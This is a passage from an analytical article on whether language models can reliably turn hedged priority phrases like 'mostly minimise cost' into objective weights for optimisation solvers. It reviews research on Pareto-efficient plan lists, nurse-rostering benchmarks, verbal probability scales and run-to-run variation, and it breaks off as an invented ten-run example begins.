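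Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, extended this idea to every value of q up to 1. They looked for a short list of plans that contains a nearly optimal one whichever q the user prefers, because small changes in q can produce very different plans. Their algorithm finds the best plan for a low value of q, then searches for the higher value at which that plan might no longer be good enough. It adds the best plan for that value to the list and repeats the search until it reaches q = 1. In the invented example above, candidate Y alone is within 12.5% of the best score at any q.

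On ARMMAN's problem, one plan reached at least 92.4% of the best available welfare score at every q tested, and a list of two plans raised that minimum to 98.2%. No list needed more than ten plans on any of the three test problems. These lists cover disagreement about how much to favour the worst-off, but every rule in the family treats the groups symmetrically, so the best plan may be missing for a health worker who thinks older women matter more in flu season.

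### Keeping the original objective

Rewriting the whole reward function also puts the organisation's existing goal at risk. In Verma and colleagues' tests, total engagement fell by 5.4% when the rule considered only the requested priorities, and by 3.9% when it also counted total engagement. Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, keep the existing objective and have a language model add a bonus to it:

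new reward = existing reward + bonus for the person's characteristics

The system works in rounds. The user makes a request such as "slightly prefer low-income mothers", without stating any weights, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translates it into small bonuses and penalties for calls to particular groups. The existing solver, unchanged, finds a plan for the new reward. A simulation then measures total utility and the share of calls that each group receives. The program turns the changes since the last round into written feedback, such as a suggestion to raise a bonus, and adds it to the next prompt.

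There is still a weight in the mathematics. Xiong and Tambe write the goal as

maximise λU − (1 − λ)C

where U is the existing utility, C measures how far the plan departs from the preferred distribution of calls, and λ is between 0 and 1. They prove that the process settles on a Pareto-efficient plan if the model's bonuses correspond to "some implicit scalarization weight" λ. That guarantee doesn't determine which trade-off the user gets. All five delivery plans are Pareto-efficient, including the one that ignores customers and the one that spends an extra $6,000 on them.

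The proof also assumes that the solver always finds the best plan, that the measure C is convex, and that the written feedback points in roughly the right direction on average. The solver assumption is doubtful here, because Verma and colleagues call finding the exact optimum computationally intractable and use an approximate method. The theory also treats every Pareto-efficient plan as the best plan for some λ, which is false for a list of separate options like the delivery plans, where no weight selects E. An earlier version of the paper, *VORTEX* (2025), includes a proof that assumes the whole two-goal problem is convex. This assumption is more plausible for a programme that can alternate between plans.

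Its appendix also shows part of a run in which the feedback went wrong. The aim was to raise the share of calls to older women from 47.6% to 50%. The first round reached 53.3%, and the program reported success but also recommended a higher bonus "to reach 50% coverage". Gemini returned the same bonuses despite this recommendation.

In the main experiment, the solver planned 400 calls a round among 800 simulated women, half of whom had low incomes. Without any preference, 22% of calls went to low-income women. With a preference for them, the share rose to 75%, and total utility fell, as it did for every preference tested. Over five rounds, utility was steadier with VORTEX than with the Decision-Language Model. Xiong and Tambe didn't test VORTEX against the Social Choice Language Model. In their comparison table, they list that system as lacking control over trade-offs, although letting the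 user choose a welfare function is a form of control.

A share of 75% means that a low-income woman was three times as likely to get a call as anyone else, which is a stronger preference than "slightly prefer" suggests. In the 2025 version, the researchers had already decided much of the trade-off in the prompt, which instructs the model to move the favoured group towards a 50% share and to keep bonuses small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02. In the run for older women, Gemini gave them +0.02 and younger women −0.01. The existing reward is 0.6 higher for a week with engagement than for a week without it, so calling an older woman instead of a younger one added as much reward as one twentieth of a week of engagement. The researchers' template and Gemini together set that trade-off, and the user had no obvious way to see it.

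Users can run VORTEX again with comments such as "more coverage, even at some cost", and two example runs ended at different trade-offs. The final choice is outside the model only if a person compares the results of several runs and picks one.

Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, give the organisation a firmer limit to set. Their system helps choose which rural health posts to upgrade. A language model adjusts how many upgrades each district gets, following written advice from experts, but the final plan must satisfy

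people covered ≥ (1 − e^(−αβ)) × the most that any plan could cover

The ministry sets α and β between 0 and 1. At least a share α of the upgrades must each add at least β times as many people as the best option available at that step. With both set to 1, guaranteed coverage is 63% of the maximum. With the values in one worked example, 0.25 and 0.5, it is about 12%. Real coverage can be much higher, but between the guarantee and the maximum, the model's interpretation of the advice still determines the trade-off.

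In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), some of the same researchers fine-tune a language model to write the whole reward function from a request. They acknowledge that an aim like "prioritize older individuals" is often ambiguous or subjective.

### Building a list of plans

With two goals, a program can produce the whole list of Pareto-efficient plans by tightening a limit step by step. In the delivery problem, it first finds the cheapest plan of all, which is A, with 40 late deliveries. It then asks for the cheapest plan with at most 39, and so on:

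| Limit on late deliveries | Cheapest plan | Cost | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | $10,000 | 40 |
| 39 | B | $11,000 | 20 |
| 19 | E | $12,500 | 12 |
| 11 | C | $13,000 | 5 |
| 4 | D | $16,000 | 0 |

Five runs are enough, because D has no late deliveries and the limit can't go any lower. If two plans cost the same, the program must keep the one with fewer late deliveries. Trying different weights instead would produce A, B, C and D but never E, so the manager wouldn't know E existed.

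The program can show the list with the differences between neighbouring plans, such as "$500 more than E, with seven fewer late deliveries". A manager can discuss that comparison with colleagues without anyone having to choose a weight.

Another approach asks the manager for a target. The solver looks for the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest:

minimise the larger of (cost − target cost) ÷ $6,000 and (late deliveries − target) ÷ 40

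The divisors are the ranges of the two goals. For a target of $12,000 and 10 late deliveries, E scores 0.08, C scores 0.17 and B scores 0.25, so the solver returns E. Ceyhan notes that suitable formulas of this type can reach every Pareto-efficient plan and that people often find targets easier to understand than weights. The divisors still affect which plan counts as closest.

### What a choice says about the exchange rate

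Once the manager has picked a plan, anyone can work backwards to the exchange rate. If the chosen plan costs more than a rejected one and has fewer late deliveries, a late delivery must be worth at least

(extra cost) ÷ (late deliveries avoided)

Similarly, rejecting a more expensive, more punctual plan sets an upper limit on the rate. Choosing C over B and D therefore puts the rate between the breakpoints of $133 and $600, and any rate in that range is consistent with the choice.

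No single rate is consistent with choosing E, because that choice implies a rate of at least $187.50 when E is compared with B and at most $71.43 when E is compared with C.

The manager may have a good reason for choosing E over both B and C. The firm may have promised a client no more than 15 late deliveries, or have only $12,500 to spend. It may also care much more about cutting late deliveries from 20 to 12 than from 12 to 5. A program should therefore test whether "the manager's rate" exists before saving it for later use. Ceyhan describes a 1976 method by Zionts and Wallenius that assumes a weighted sum and infers the weights from choices between pairs of plans. No such weights fit the manager's choice of E, so the software should save the limit instead, if the manager can say what it is.

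### Who writes the list

The person or program that draws up the list can influence the answer without making the final choice. If the manager sees only A, C and D, and thinks a late delivery costs the firm $100, he or she would choose C, although B is better at that rate. Choosing C would also seem to imply a rate anywhere from $86 to $600, instead of the narrower range of $133 to $600.

A short list can also hide a contradiction. Choosing E from a list of A, E and D implies a rate between $89 and $292, which looks reasonable. The software might then store $150 as the rate and return C instead of E the next day.

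The Social Choice Language Model has a version of this problem. Gemini writes every candidate and picks the starting point for each new round, so how it interprets the request affects what the adjudicator can choose from. With simulated scores, Gemini also writes the measure of success for each wish. One of its sample functions was supposed to focus on young mothers but, according to the list of characteristics in the prompt, rewarded women with a sixth- to ninth-grade education. A scorer can reject a mistake like that unless all the candidates share it.

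For two goals, the remedy is to show every Pareto-efficient plan, or at least to publish the rule for leaving some out. This becomes impractical with more goals. If 1,000 plans had random, unrelated scores, about 7 would be Pareto-efficient on two goals, 29 on three and 157 on five. Generating them also takes longer. With five goals, using one as the objective and trying every combination of ten limits on each of the other four takes 10,000 solver runs. Kim and colleagues add that even a complete set gives decision-makers no guidance on how to choose from it.

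Interactive methods avoid the long list by showing a few plans at a time. In NIMBUS, an established method that Ceyhan reviews, the user looks at one plan and marks which goals should improve and which may get worse. A manager looking at C could ask for a lower cost and accept up to 15 late deliveries, and the solver would return E. ParetoChat lets the user make such requests in ordinary language and save or reject each plan. In tests with a simulated decision-maker, Ceyhan found that ParetoChat needed fewer plans than established methods but that its results were less consistent in quality. The language model still chooses the formula for each search, so a manager who asks for "something a bit cheaper" sees only the plan that this formula returns and may never learn about the others.

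## Do hedged phrases determine a number?

When a language model reads "mostly minimise cost, but keep customers happy" and sets a price on late deliveries, it relies on "mostly" having a fairly definite meaning. If a competent reader can tell from the word roughly how much the manager would spend to avoid a late delivery, inferring a weight is sensible and saves everyone time. If the word means only that cost matters more than keeping customers happy, the size of the weight comes from the model, and the manager hasn't agreed to that number even if they stand by every word of the request.

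"Ideally", "if possible" and "strongly prefer" don't specify a weight. A strong preference outranks a slight one, but a weighted sum also requires a number for how much more it matters.

### Nurses' requests without the numbers

SoftOR, the benchmark that Goel and colleagues built, includes 15 nurse-rostering problems from a public collection. In the originals, each nurse's request to work or avoid a shift has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Leaving a required position empty costs 100 points, and each surplus nurse on a shift costs 1. The best roster minimises

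V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + 100U + O

where V₁, V₂ and V₃ count the refused requests at each weight, U counts empty positions and O counts surplus staff. Every roster must also obey hard constraints, such as limits on working time and on consecutive days.

Goel and colleagues removed the numbers and substituted phrases:

| Published weight | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | slightly prefers |
| 2 | prefers |
| 3 | strongly prefers |
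| 100, for an empty position | "far more serious" than surplus staff |

The researchers instructed the language model to infer any penalties from the text. A solver then found the best roster under the model's weights, and the researchers scored that roster with the published weights. In a second version, the model wrote code with placeholders, and a program filled in weights the researchers had supplied, which were 1, 2, 3 and 100.

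All the systems used Gemini 3.8 Flash. Besides ASTOR, Chain-of-Experts and direct code generation, they included Chain-of-Thought, which reasons in steps before writing code, and ORThought, which can repair code that crashes. The table shows how many of the 15 rosters were optimal, valid but not optimal, and invalid or missing.

| System | Inferred: optimal | Inferred: worse | Inferred: invalid | Supplied: optimal | Supplied: invalid |
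|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct code generation | 9 | 6 (by 1–2 points) | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 9 | 6 (by 1–6 points) | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| ORThought | 8 | 5 (by 1–3 points) | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| ASTOR | 8 | 7 (by 1–4 points) | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 7 | 8 (by 1–2 points) | 0 | 13 | 2 |

When the model had to write the roster itself, without a solver, it never found an optimal one. In the first version, it produced two valid rosters, which missed the optimum by 407 and 897 points. It produced no valid rosters in the second.

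The two versions used the same scheduling problems and language model, and differed only in whether the model was given the weights. With inferred weights, the five systems that used a solver produced 32 valid but suboptimal rosters. With supplied weights, every valid roster they produced was optimal. The shortfalls therefore came from the inferred weights, not from mistakes in the scheduling rules. There were six problems that none of the five systems solved with inferred weights. With supplied weights, all five solved five of these problems, and ASTOR solved the sixth.

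The number of invalid rosters rose from 2 to 10 when the weights were supplied. A weight of 3 points for a strong request doesn't help a model code a rule about weekends. Eight of the ten failures came from two problems, and each system tried each problem only once, so the increase may not mean much.

The shortfalls were small, and 21 of the 32 were a single point, the penalty for refusing one slight request. An extra empty position would have added 100 points, so the models evidently weighted empty positions heavily enough to reflect "far more serious". That phrase doesn't require a precise weight, because 50 and 5,000 would probably lead to the same roster. The errors more likely came from the finer distinctions among the requests.

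The four systems that always produced valid rosters satisfied about 88% of the nurses' requests, counted by weight, without being given the weights. A supporter of inference could be fairly pleased with this, and a ward that now draws up its roster by hand might happily accept an occasional lost point.

### Many weights fit the same order

The published weights are only one convention. Goel and colleagues point out that 3, 14, 86 and 1,592 would put the four phrases in the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 100. They say the test measures whether models can recover the order from language, but a model that recovered it perfectly could still lose points for using different weights.

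Suppose a ward can grant either one strong request or four slight ones. With weights of 3 and 1, refusing the strong request adds a penalty of 3 and refusing the four slight ones adds 4, so the solver refuses the strong request. With weights of 10 and 1, the penalties are 10 and 4, so it refuses the slight ones. Both sets of weights are consistent with the wording. The decision changes when a strong request is worth four slight ones, and a reader can't tell from "strongly" and "slightly" whether the ward values it at more or less than that.

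Some decisions depend only on the order. Let a be the weight of a slight request, b the amount by which an ordinary request exceeds it, and c the amount by which a strong request exceeds an ordinary one. The penalty for refused requests is then

a × (all refused requests) + b × (refused ordinary or strong requests) + c × (refused strong requests)

If one roster is no worse than another on all three counts, it is at least as good under every set of weights that keeps the order. If it is better on one count and worse on another, the decision depends on the sizes. The costs in points for four such decisions are:

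| Options for what to refuse | Weights 1, 2, 3 | Weights 3, 14, 86 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary or one strong | Ordinary (2 against 3) | Ordinary (14 against 86) |
| One strong or four slight | Strong (3 against 4) | Four slight (86 against 12) |
| One strong or two ordinary | Strong (3 against 4) | Two ordinary (86 against 28) |
| Two ordinary, or one strong and one slight | Tie (4 against 4) | Two ordinary (28 against 89) |

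Only the first decision is the same under any weights that keep the order of the priorities. It is unclear how many of SoftOR's nurse problems are like that. The systems found the published optimum in 41 of 75 attempts with inferred weights, but some of those problems may have the same best roster under any weights that keep the order. Goel and colleagues report the rosters' penalties but not the weights the models chose. Solving each problem again with several order-preserving sets of weights would show how much of the success depended on interpreting "strongly" well.

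Nurses' requests are also an easier case than the delivery manager's sentence. Every request weight applies to the same thing, one refused request, so "a strong request matters more than a slight one" has a clear meaning. The delivery manager's "mostly minimise cost" must compare some amount of money with some amount of lateness, since it can hardly mean that one dollar matters more than one late delivery. The manager hasn't given either amount, and without them we can't tell from the phrase even which weight should be larger.

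The nurse problems also contain a small gap of this kind. The phrase "far more serious" compares empty positions with surplus staff but doesn't cover requests, so a model still has to choose whether to penalize one surplus nurse as heavily as refusing a slight request. The published weights for the two are equal.

### What people mean by "strongly"

Researchers have directly measured how people interpret phrases of importance, mostly to test the analytic hierarchy process. Software for this method can convert phrases into scores on a 1–9 scale, where "moderately preferred" becomes 3 and "strongly preferred" 5.

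Huizingh and Vrolijk (1996), in *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, tested this conversion on 180 students in Groningen who had to choose a room to rent. The rooms differed in rent, size, location, type of house and facilities. About half the students compared these features in words and the rest in numbers. Each student also divided 100 points among four rooms and rated another 25 from 0 to 100, so the researchers could check the method's predictions against the student's own scores.

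The conversion table tended to exaggerate the students' preferences. Numbers predicted their scores slightly better than words did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Huizingh and Vrolijk concluded that the ease of using words may be worth a small loss of quality when accuracy isn't the top priority.

The exaggeration can change the plan in the delivery problem. If the code divides each goal by its range and weights cost and lateness equally, it prices a late delivery at $150. If the manager says cost is "strongly" more important, code that follows the standard table divides that price by 5, to $30, and the solver returns plan A. But if the manager means about twice as important, the price should be $75, and the solver would return plan B.

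The Groningen students also had two advantages that the manager lacks. They picked their phrases from an ordered list of nine, so they could see where "moderately" stood in relation to the others. They made many comparisons as well, and Huizingh and Vrolijk suggest that errors in converting individual phrases may partly cancel out. With a single "mostly" in a request, there are no other errors to offset the first.

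Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, asked people to show what such phrases meant by adjusting the heights of bars. The participants also used the phrases to compare the areas of different shapes. The meaning of a phrase varied from person to person and with the things being compared. Other conversion scales gave more accurate estimates than the usual 1-to-9 scale, so the conversion can be improved. But no fixed scale can allow for the fact that a person may use "strongly" to mean one ratio when choosing among vans and another when choosing among warehouses.

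Two areas have a correct ratio that anyone can measure with a ruler. The importance of happy customers can't be measured that way, so there is little reason to expect people's words for it to be more consistent than their words for area.

Words of obligation show a similar pattern. Lomotan, Michel and colleagues (2010), in *How "Should" We Write Guideline Recommendations?*, surveyed people in health services about words that medical guidelines use, such as "must", "should" and "may". On a scale up to 100, the median rating was 100 for "must", with little disagreement, and 37 for "may". Ratings of the words in between varied widely and overlapped, although respondents could still put some of them in order. These results make "must" a reasonable sign of a hard constraint, but they give less support to the sharp line SoftOR draws between "should" and "would like" in its travel problems.

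### Probability words in 19 models

Researchers have studied words for probability, such as "likely", far more than words for importance, in both people and language models, but the two are only analogous. Importance has no upper limit or common unit, while probability runs from 0 to 100%. Over many forecasts, researchers can also check how often "likely" events happen, but no later event can show whether "mostly" was worth $100. Results for probability words can show whether models grasp the size a vague expression implies under favourable conditions, but not what they do with a manager's priorities.

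In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. Each model, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open models, rated each expression ten times. The researchers compared the averages with a benchmark that combines 20 earlier studies of people.

The models' average ratings followed the same order as people's. The models rated "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly as people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models rated about 51 and people about 37. Earlier studies found that some people read this word as close to zero and others as close to 50.

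Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people do. The gap was slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive. Asking the models to explain their answers didn't remove the upward shift.

The models' numbers were also more regular than people's. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. The models' numbers added up to about 96, and people's to 85. Likewise, an evenly spaced set of weights, such as 1, 2 and 3, might look reasonable but be more regular than what the nurses had in mind.

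In another test, each model received a number and chose a word or phrase for it. In a separate query, the model received that phrase and turned it back into a number. Petridis and colleagues ran this test 150 times for each model and measured the average distance between the two numbers.

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of phrases. If its final answers take k evenly spaced values, each value covers a stretch 100 ÷ k wide, and the average distance from the middle of that stretch is a quarter of its width:

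smallest possible average error = 25 ÷ k

GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its average error would have been about 1.7 if it had been perfectly consistent. A model that always ended at 50, whatever the starting number, would be off by 25 on average.

| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
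| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

The large models evidently map these phrases to numbers consistently, which supports letting a model infer the number. Four of the smaller models did worse than always answering 50, so a firm that uses a small model to save money has less reason to trust the numbers it infers from hedged phrases. An error of 4.5 points would also matter more for weights, where ratios count, because it makes little difference to a value of 50 but can nearly double a value of 5.

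A low error shows that a model converts phrases to numbers and back consistently, but its numbers could still differ from everyone else's. A model that always turned "possible" into 51, and 51 into "possible", would have no error on this test, though the average for people is about 37.

Petridis and colleagues left comparative expressions such as "more likely than" for future work. They note that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. Statements of priority are usually comparisons, even when the speaker leaves out the second half. "Mostly minimise cost" means cost matters more than something else, so the study didn't test the kind of phrase most relevant to business priorities.

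### The crowd's meaning and the manager's

An earlier study shows why a good average may not help a particular manager. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten language models sentences in which a named speaker believes it is "likely" or "doubtful" that, for example, her boss has two pets. Both groups estimated the probability that the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points.

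Seven of the ten models matched the crowd better than the average participant did. But even the most popular answer for each of the 14 expressions matched only 27.6% of people's answers on average, so a model that always gave the most popular answer would still typically give a different number from most people.

Belem and colleagues then used statements that a reader could recognise as true or false, such as ones naming a country's capital. They still asked what the speaker believed. For the six best models, the average answer was 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's answers changed far less.

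Those models are more than two years old. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones, but they presented the words without any statement, so their results don't show whether the problem has gone away. Nobody seems to have tested whether the problem also affects priorities. If it does, a model that rates late deliveries as ruinous might turn "ideally" into a large penalty, whatever the manager meant.

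People also use context to interpret hedged phrases, often sensibly. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%. In one study they cite, people took the word to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. A model that considers the business setting when it interprets "ideally" may be doing what a human colleague would do.

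People may also hedge to be polite. Ulmer and colleagues report that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, such as a manager. A dispatcher who tells the director that "ideally we'd avoid late deliveries" may regard late deliveries as a disaster. If the director types the same sentence into a planning tool, it may express only a mild wish. The model therefore needs information about the speaker to estimate how much "ideally" weakens the priority.

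Words for frequency are just as loose. In their review, Huizingh and Vrolijk cite a 1974 paper titled "Sometimes frequently means seldom" and a study of physicians in which "very likely" meant anything from 30% to 99%. "Mostly" is probably closer to these words than to "strongly prefer", because it usually describes how often something happens or how much of something there is.

Their review also cites several studies which found that individuals interpret these expressions fairly consistently over time, even though people disagree with each other about them. A firm could therefore learn what each manager means by "mostly" from a few past choices and reuse the result. However, Pöyhönen and colleagues' findings suggest that a meaning learnt from one set of options may not carry over to another.

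### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have compared the weights that language models give to priority phrases with the weights that the people who wrote the phrases would give. SoftOR comes close to measuring the models' weights, but its benchmark designers chose the reference weights without asking any nurse or ward manager whether a strong request should count for three slight ones.

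The closest study of people is *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which surveyed members of the public about how to allocate donor hearts and fitted a weighted sum to their preferences. Some participants also explained their preferences in writing. Language models that could read these explanations predicted people's answers no better than the weighted sum did, so in this survey the explanations added nothing measurable to what people's choices had already shown. But participants were explaining choices, not making short hedged requests, so the result bears only indirectly on "mostly".

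An experiment to settle the matter would recruit managers with a real stake in the plans. Each would choose between pairs of plans, such as B and C, until the choices narrowed down the price they put on a late delivery. Each would also type a request in ordinary words, half of them before making the choices, in case choosing affects the wording. Managers whose choices fit no single price, such as anyone who insists on plan E, would need to be handled separately. The experimenters would then give language models each request, along with the plans' costs and late deliveries, and prompt them for a price in dollars so that scaling couldn't distort it.

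The controls would be the most informative part of the test. Each model should also set the penalty for the same problem with the hedge deleted, and again with another manager's hedge in its place. If the manager's own wording brings the penalty no closer to the correct value than the controls do, the model isn't getting the penalty's size from the phrase, however sensible its answer looks. Experienced human analysts should do the same task. If they can't recover the correct penalty either, the sentence doesn't contain the information, so a better model couldn't recover it from the sentence.

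With several problems and several requests from each manager, researchers could work out where the differences in price come from:

log p = phrase + problem + person + remainder

Taking the logarithm makes a change from $50 to $100 count the same as a change from $100 to $200. If the phrase explained most of the variation, a model could learn to translate each hedged phrase reliably into a number. If the problem explained most of it, the model would learn more from details such as the delivery contracts than from the wording. If the person explained most of it, the firm should measure what each manager means once and save the result. If much of the variation remained unexplained, none of the three would be a safe basis for a weight.

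A cheaper version could use the nurse problems. Researchers would ask ward managers whether they would grant one strong request or two slight ones, then raise the number of slight requests until the managers switched. A manager who would grant the strong request over four slight ones, but not over five, treats it as worth between four and five slight requests. Under the published weights, the switch would come at four. Researchers could read the same ratio directly from the code that a language model writes. Some managers might never switch, which would mean that they rank a strong request above any number of slight ones, and no weight would describe that ranking. Others might object that four disappointed nurses are worse than one, whatever words the nurses used.

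The spread of the managers' answers would also limit how often any model can return the right plan. Suppose that equal numbers of the managers who write "mostly" about the five delivery plans have prices of $30, $100 and $300. The right plans at these prices are A, B and C respectively, so a model given only the phrase can't return the right plan for more than a third of these managers.

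## Do repeated runs produce the same objective?

If "mostly" doesn't determine a number, the language model has to supply one, and it may supply a different one on the next run. Suppose the dispatcher submits the same request every morning, and the model's weights lead to plan A on Monday and plan C on Tuesday. Over the two days, the firm spends $23,000 and makes 45 late deliveries. Running plan B on both days would have cost $22,000, with 40 late deliveries.

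On Tuesday the firm paid $133 to avoid each late delivery, after refusing to pay $50 to avoid each one on Monday. It is therefore worse off on both goals, whatever price the manager would put on a late delivery.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

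probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here z is a token's score, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. Suppose the model has written "cost weight = 0." and, at a temperature of 1, the next digit has a 30% chance of being 8, a 40% chance of being 7, a 20% chance of being 6 and a 10% chance of being 5. The same request to the same model can then produce any of four weights.

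Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most likely token more often. At 0.5, the chance of a 7 rises to 53%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. This removes most, though perhaps not all, of the variation from sampling. Rounding errors on a shared server can depend on what else the server is processing, and can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

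Temperature zero doesn't protect against changes in wording. If a manager types "mainly keep costs down" instead, the model's scores change. Suppose the chance of a cost weight of 8 rises from 30% to 36% and the chance of a 7 falls from 40% to 34%. Sampling would then produce an 8 slightly more often, but temperature zero would switch from always producing a 7 to always producing an 8.

Switching to another model also changes the scores. Even a firm that never switches may face this problem, because AI companies update their models.

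The form of the objective can also vary between runs, from a weighted sum to a ranking. In the ParetoChat session that Ceyhan described, two requests with the same grammar produced one of each. Temperature zero keeps the form the same for an exact repeat, but not for a new wording or model. A change of form can matter more than a change in a weight, because under a strict ranking even a small gain on a higher priority outweighs any loss on a lower one.

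### An exchange rate from travel data

No study seems to have directly measured how much a language model's objective weights or penalties vary when it receives the same soft priorities several times. Han and colleagues had models derive weights by comparing goals in pairs, at a temperature of 0.7, but their main results average the accuracy of the final answers over three runs, so they don't show whether the weights changed. Goel and colleagues ran each system only once on each problem in their nurse-rostering test.

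The closest evidence on an exchange rate comes from transport research. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models to propose formulas for how travellers choose between car, bus, plane and train. Fitting a formula to the study's 1,000 simulated trips gives a weight on travel time and a weight on cost. Dividing the time weight by the cost weight gives the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save a minute.

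OpenAI's o3 proposed eight formulas in response to two prompts. Their values of time ranged from £0.197 to £0.364 a minute, or about £12 to £22 an hour. All eight used the same data, so the difference came from the form of the formula. However, the best-fitting formula was the same for both prompts and gave £0.198 a minute. Most of the other commercial models also proposed formulas whose values were close to the true one.

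The data explain much of this agreement. Once a model had proposed a formula, 1,000 recorded choices determined the exchange rate, and the formula could be judged by how well it fitted them. The delivery manager's sentence comes with no record of past choices. Sfeir and colleagues also ran one prompt five times on each model and compared how well the formulas fitted, but not the value of time. The fit varied between runs, although the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

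### Less information, more variation

*BBOWP-Bench* (Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models set up a search when nobody can write the objective as a formula. One task is to tune a machine-learning program by trying different settings. The language model reads a description and decides which settings to adjust, over what ranges and with which search algorithm. Its score is the share of 2,000 randomly generated set-ups that the model's matches or beats.

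For three of the 23 tasks, the researchers had each model write three set-ups at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.2's scores on the machine-learning task were:

| Description | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full details of the settings | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Partial clues | 0.564 | 0.287 |
| Background only | 0.497 | 0.280 |

With partial clues, a standard deviation of 0.287 means that one attempt might beat 85% of the random set-ups and another only 28%. However, three attempts are very few, and the pattern has exceptions. On the same task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores varied more with full details than with only the background (0.107 against 0.055). On another task with partial clues, its scores didn't vary at all because it got zero, the lowest possible score, all three times.

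Different models also filled in the same missing information differently. One task involved the wall thickness of a car's crash box, a part that absorbs energy in a collision. The background-only description gave no dimensions, and the valid range was 0.7 to 3.

| Model | Range it chose to search |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8 to 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0005 to 0.02 |

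GPT-5 mini's range would make sense if it used metres and the others used millimetres. None of its values was valid. If an objective measured cost in thousands of dollars in one run and in dollars in the next, the same kind of error could turn a price of $100 per late delivery into 10 cents.

Yamada and colleagues scored ranges and algorithms, not weights, and they didn't test how rewording a description affects the result.

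### Changing the prompt or the model

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied requirements that prompts leave out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks. For example, a travel adviser should warn people about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked how often the answers met each of the 20, stated or not.

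Models often guessed omitted requirements correctly, meeting them at least 98% of the time in 41% of cases. But their success depended more on the rest of the prompt than it did for stated requirements. The standard deviation between prompts was 8.9 percentage points for omitted requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Because the prompts stated different sets of requirements, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

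Updating the model caused similar problems. For about 6% of omitted requirements, the share of answers that met the requirement fell by more than 20 percentage points after an update, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, its answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. A pass-or-fail requirement is also simpler than a weight. Still, a model that leaves out the penalty for late deliveries has omitted a requirement, and a firm that upgrades its model could get a different trade-off even if nobody edits the prompt.

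When Petridis and colleagues had 19 models turn probability words into numbers, asking for an explanation usually narrowed the spread of each model's ten answers but widened the differences between models. A firm that asks its model for reasons would see steadier numbers and might trust them more, even though they might be further than before from the equally steady numbers another firm gets from a different model.

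However, several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much more varied numbers for "possible" across runs when they had to explain their answers. The word has two common readings, and explaining may have led the models to use one in some runs and the other in the rest. When it had to explain its answers, the small model GPT-5.4 nano gave values for "impossible" ranging from near zero to 90%. All of these tests used a single set of instructions for each condition, so they don't show how rewording the instructions would affect the results.

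### When the objective is already fixed

Repeated runs agree much more closely when the model doesn't have to guess any priorities. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol full mathematical descriptions of ten problem classes in stock control, queueing and choosing which products to sell. For each class, the model wrote ten algorithms from the same prompt.

Three of the 100 algorithms didn't produce valid results. Most of the others performed almost identically to the rest of their class. In two classes of stock-control problem, average costs varied by less than 1.3 percentage points. The widest gap in stock control was 6.8 points, for a distribution network with several levels. In one product-choice class, nine valid algorithms produced the same revenue.

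The code could still vary. In one queueing class, all ten algorithms used the same general method but differed in details and stopping rules. Every one came within 0.7% of the best possible result.

Each of these problems came with its objective, so the model had to pursue a given trade-off rather than choose one. Together with the BBOWP-Bench results, this suggests that missing information causes much of the variation, but the two studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would give one model the same delivery problem with and without the price of a late delivery.

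### A test with ten runs

A firm can run such a test itself by sending the model the same request and the same plans several times, each in a new conversation, and saving the code. If the code uses a weighted sum, the firm calculates the price of a late delivery from the weights and divisors. A ranking or a limit has no single price, so the firm records the order of the goals or the limit instead. It then solves every version on the same plans and compares the choices.

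Suppose that ten runs all produce weighted sums that divide each goal by its range over plans A to D ($6,000 and 40 deliveries). The results are invented:

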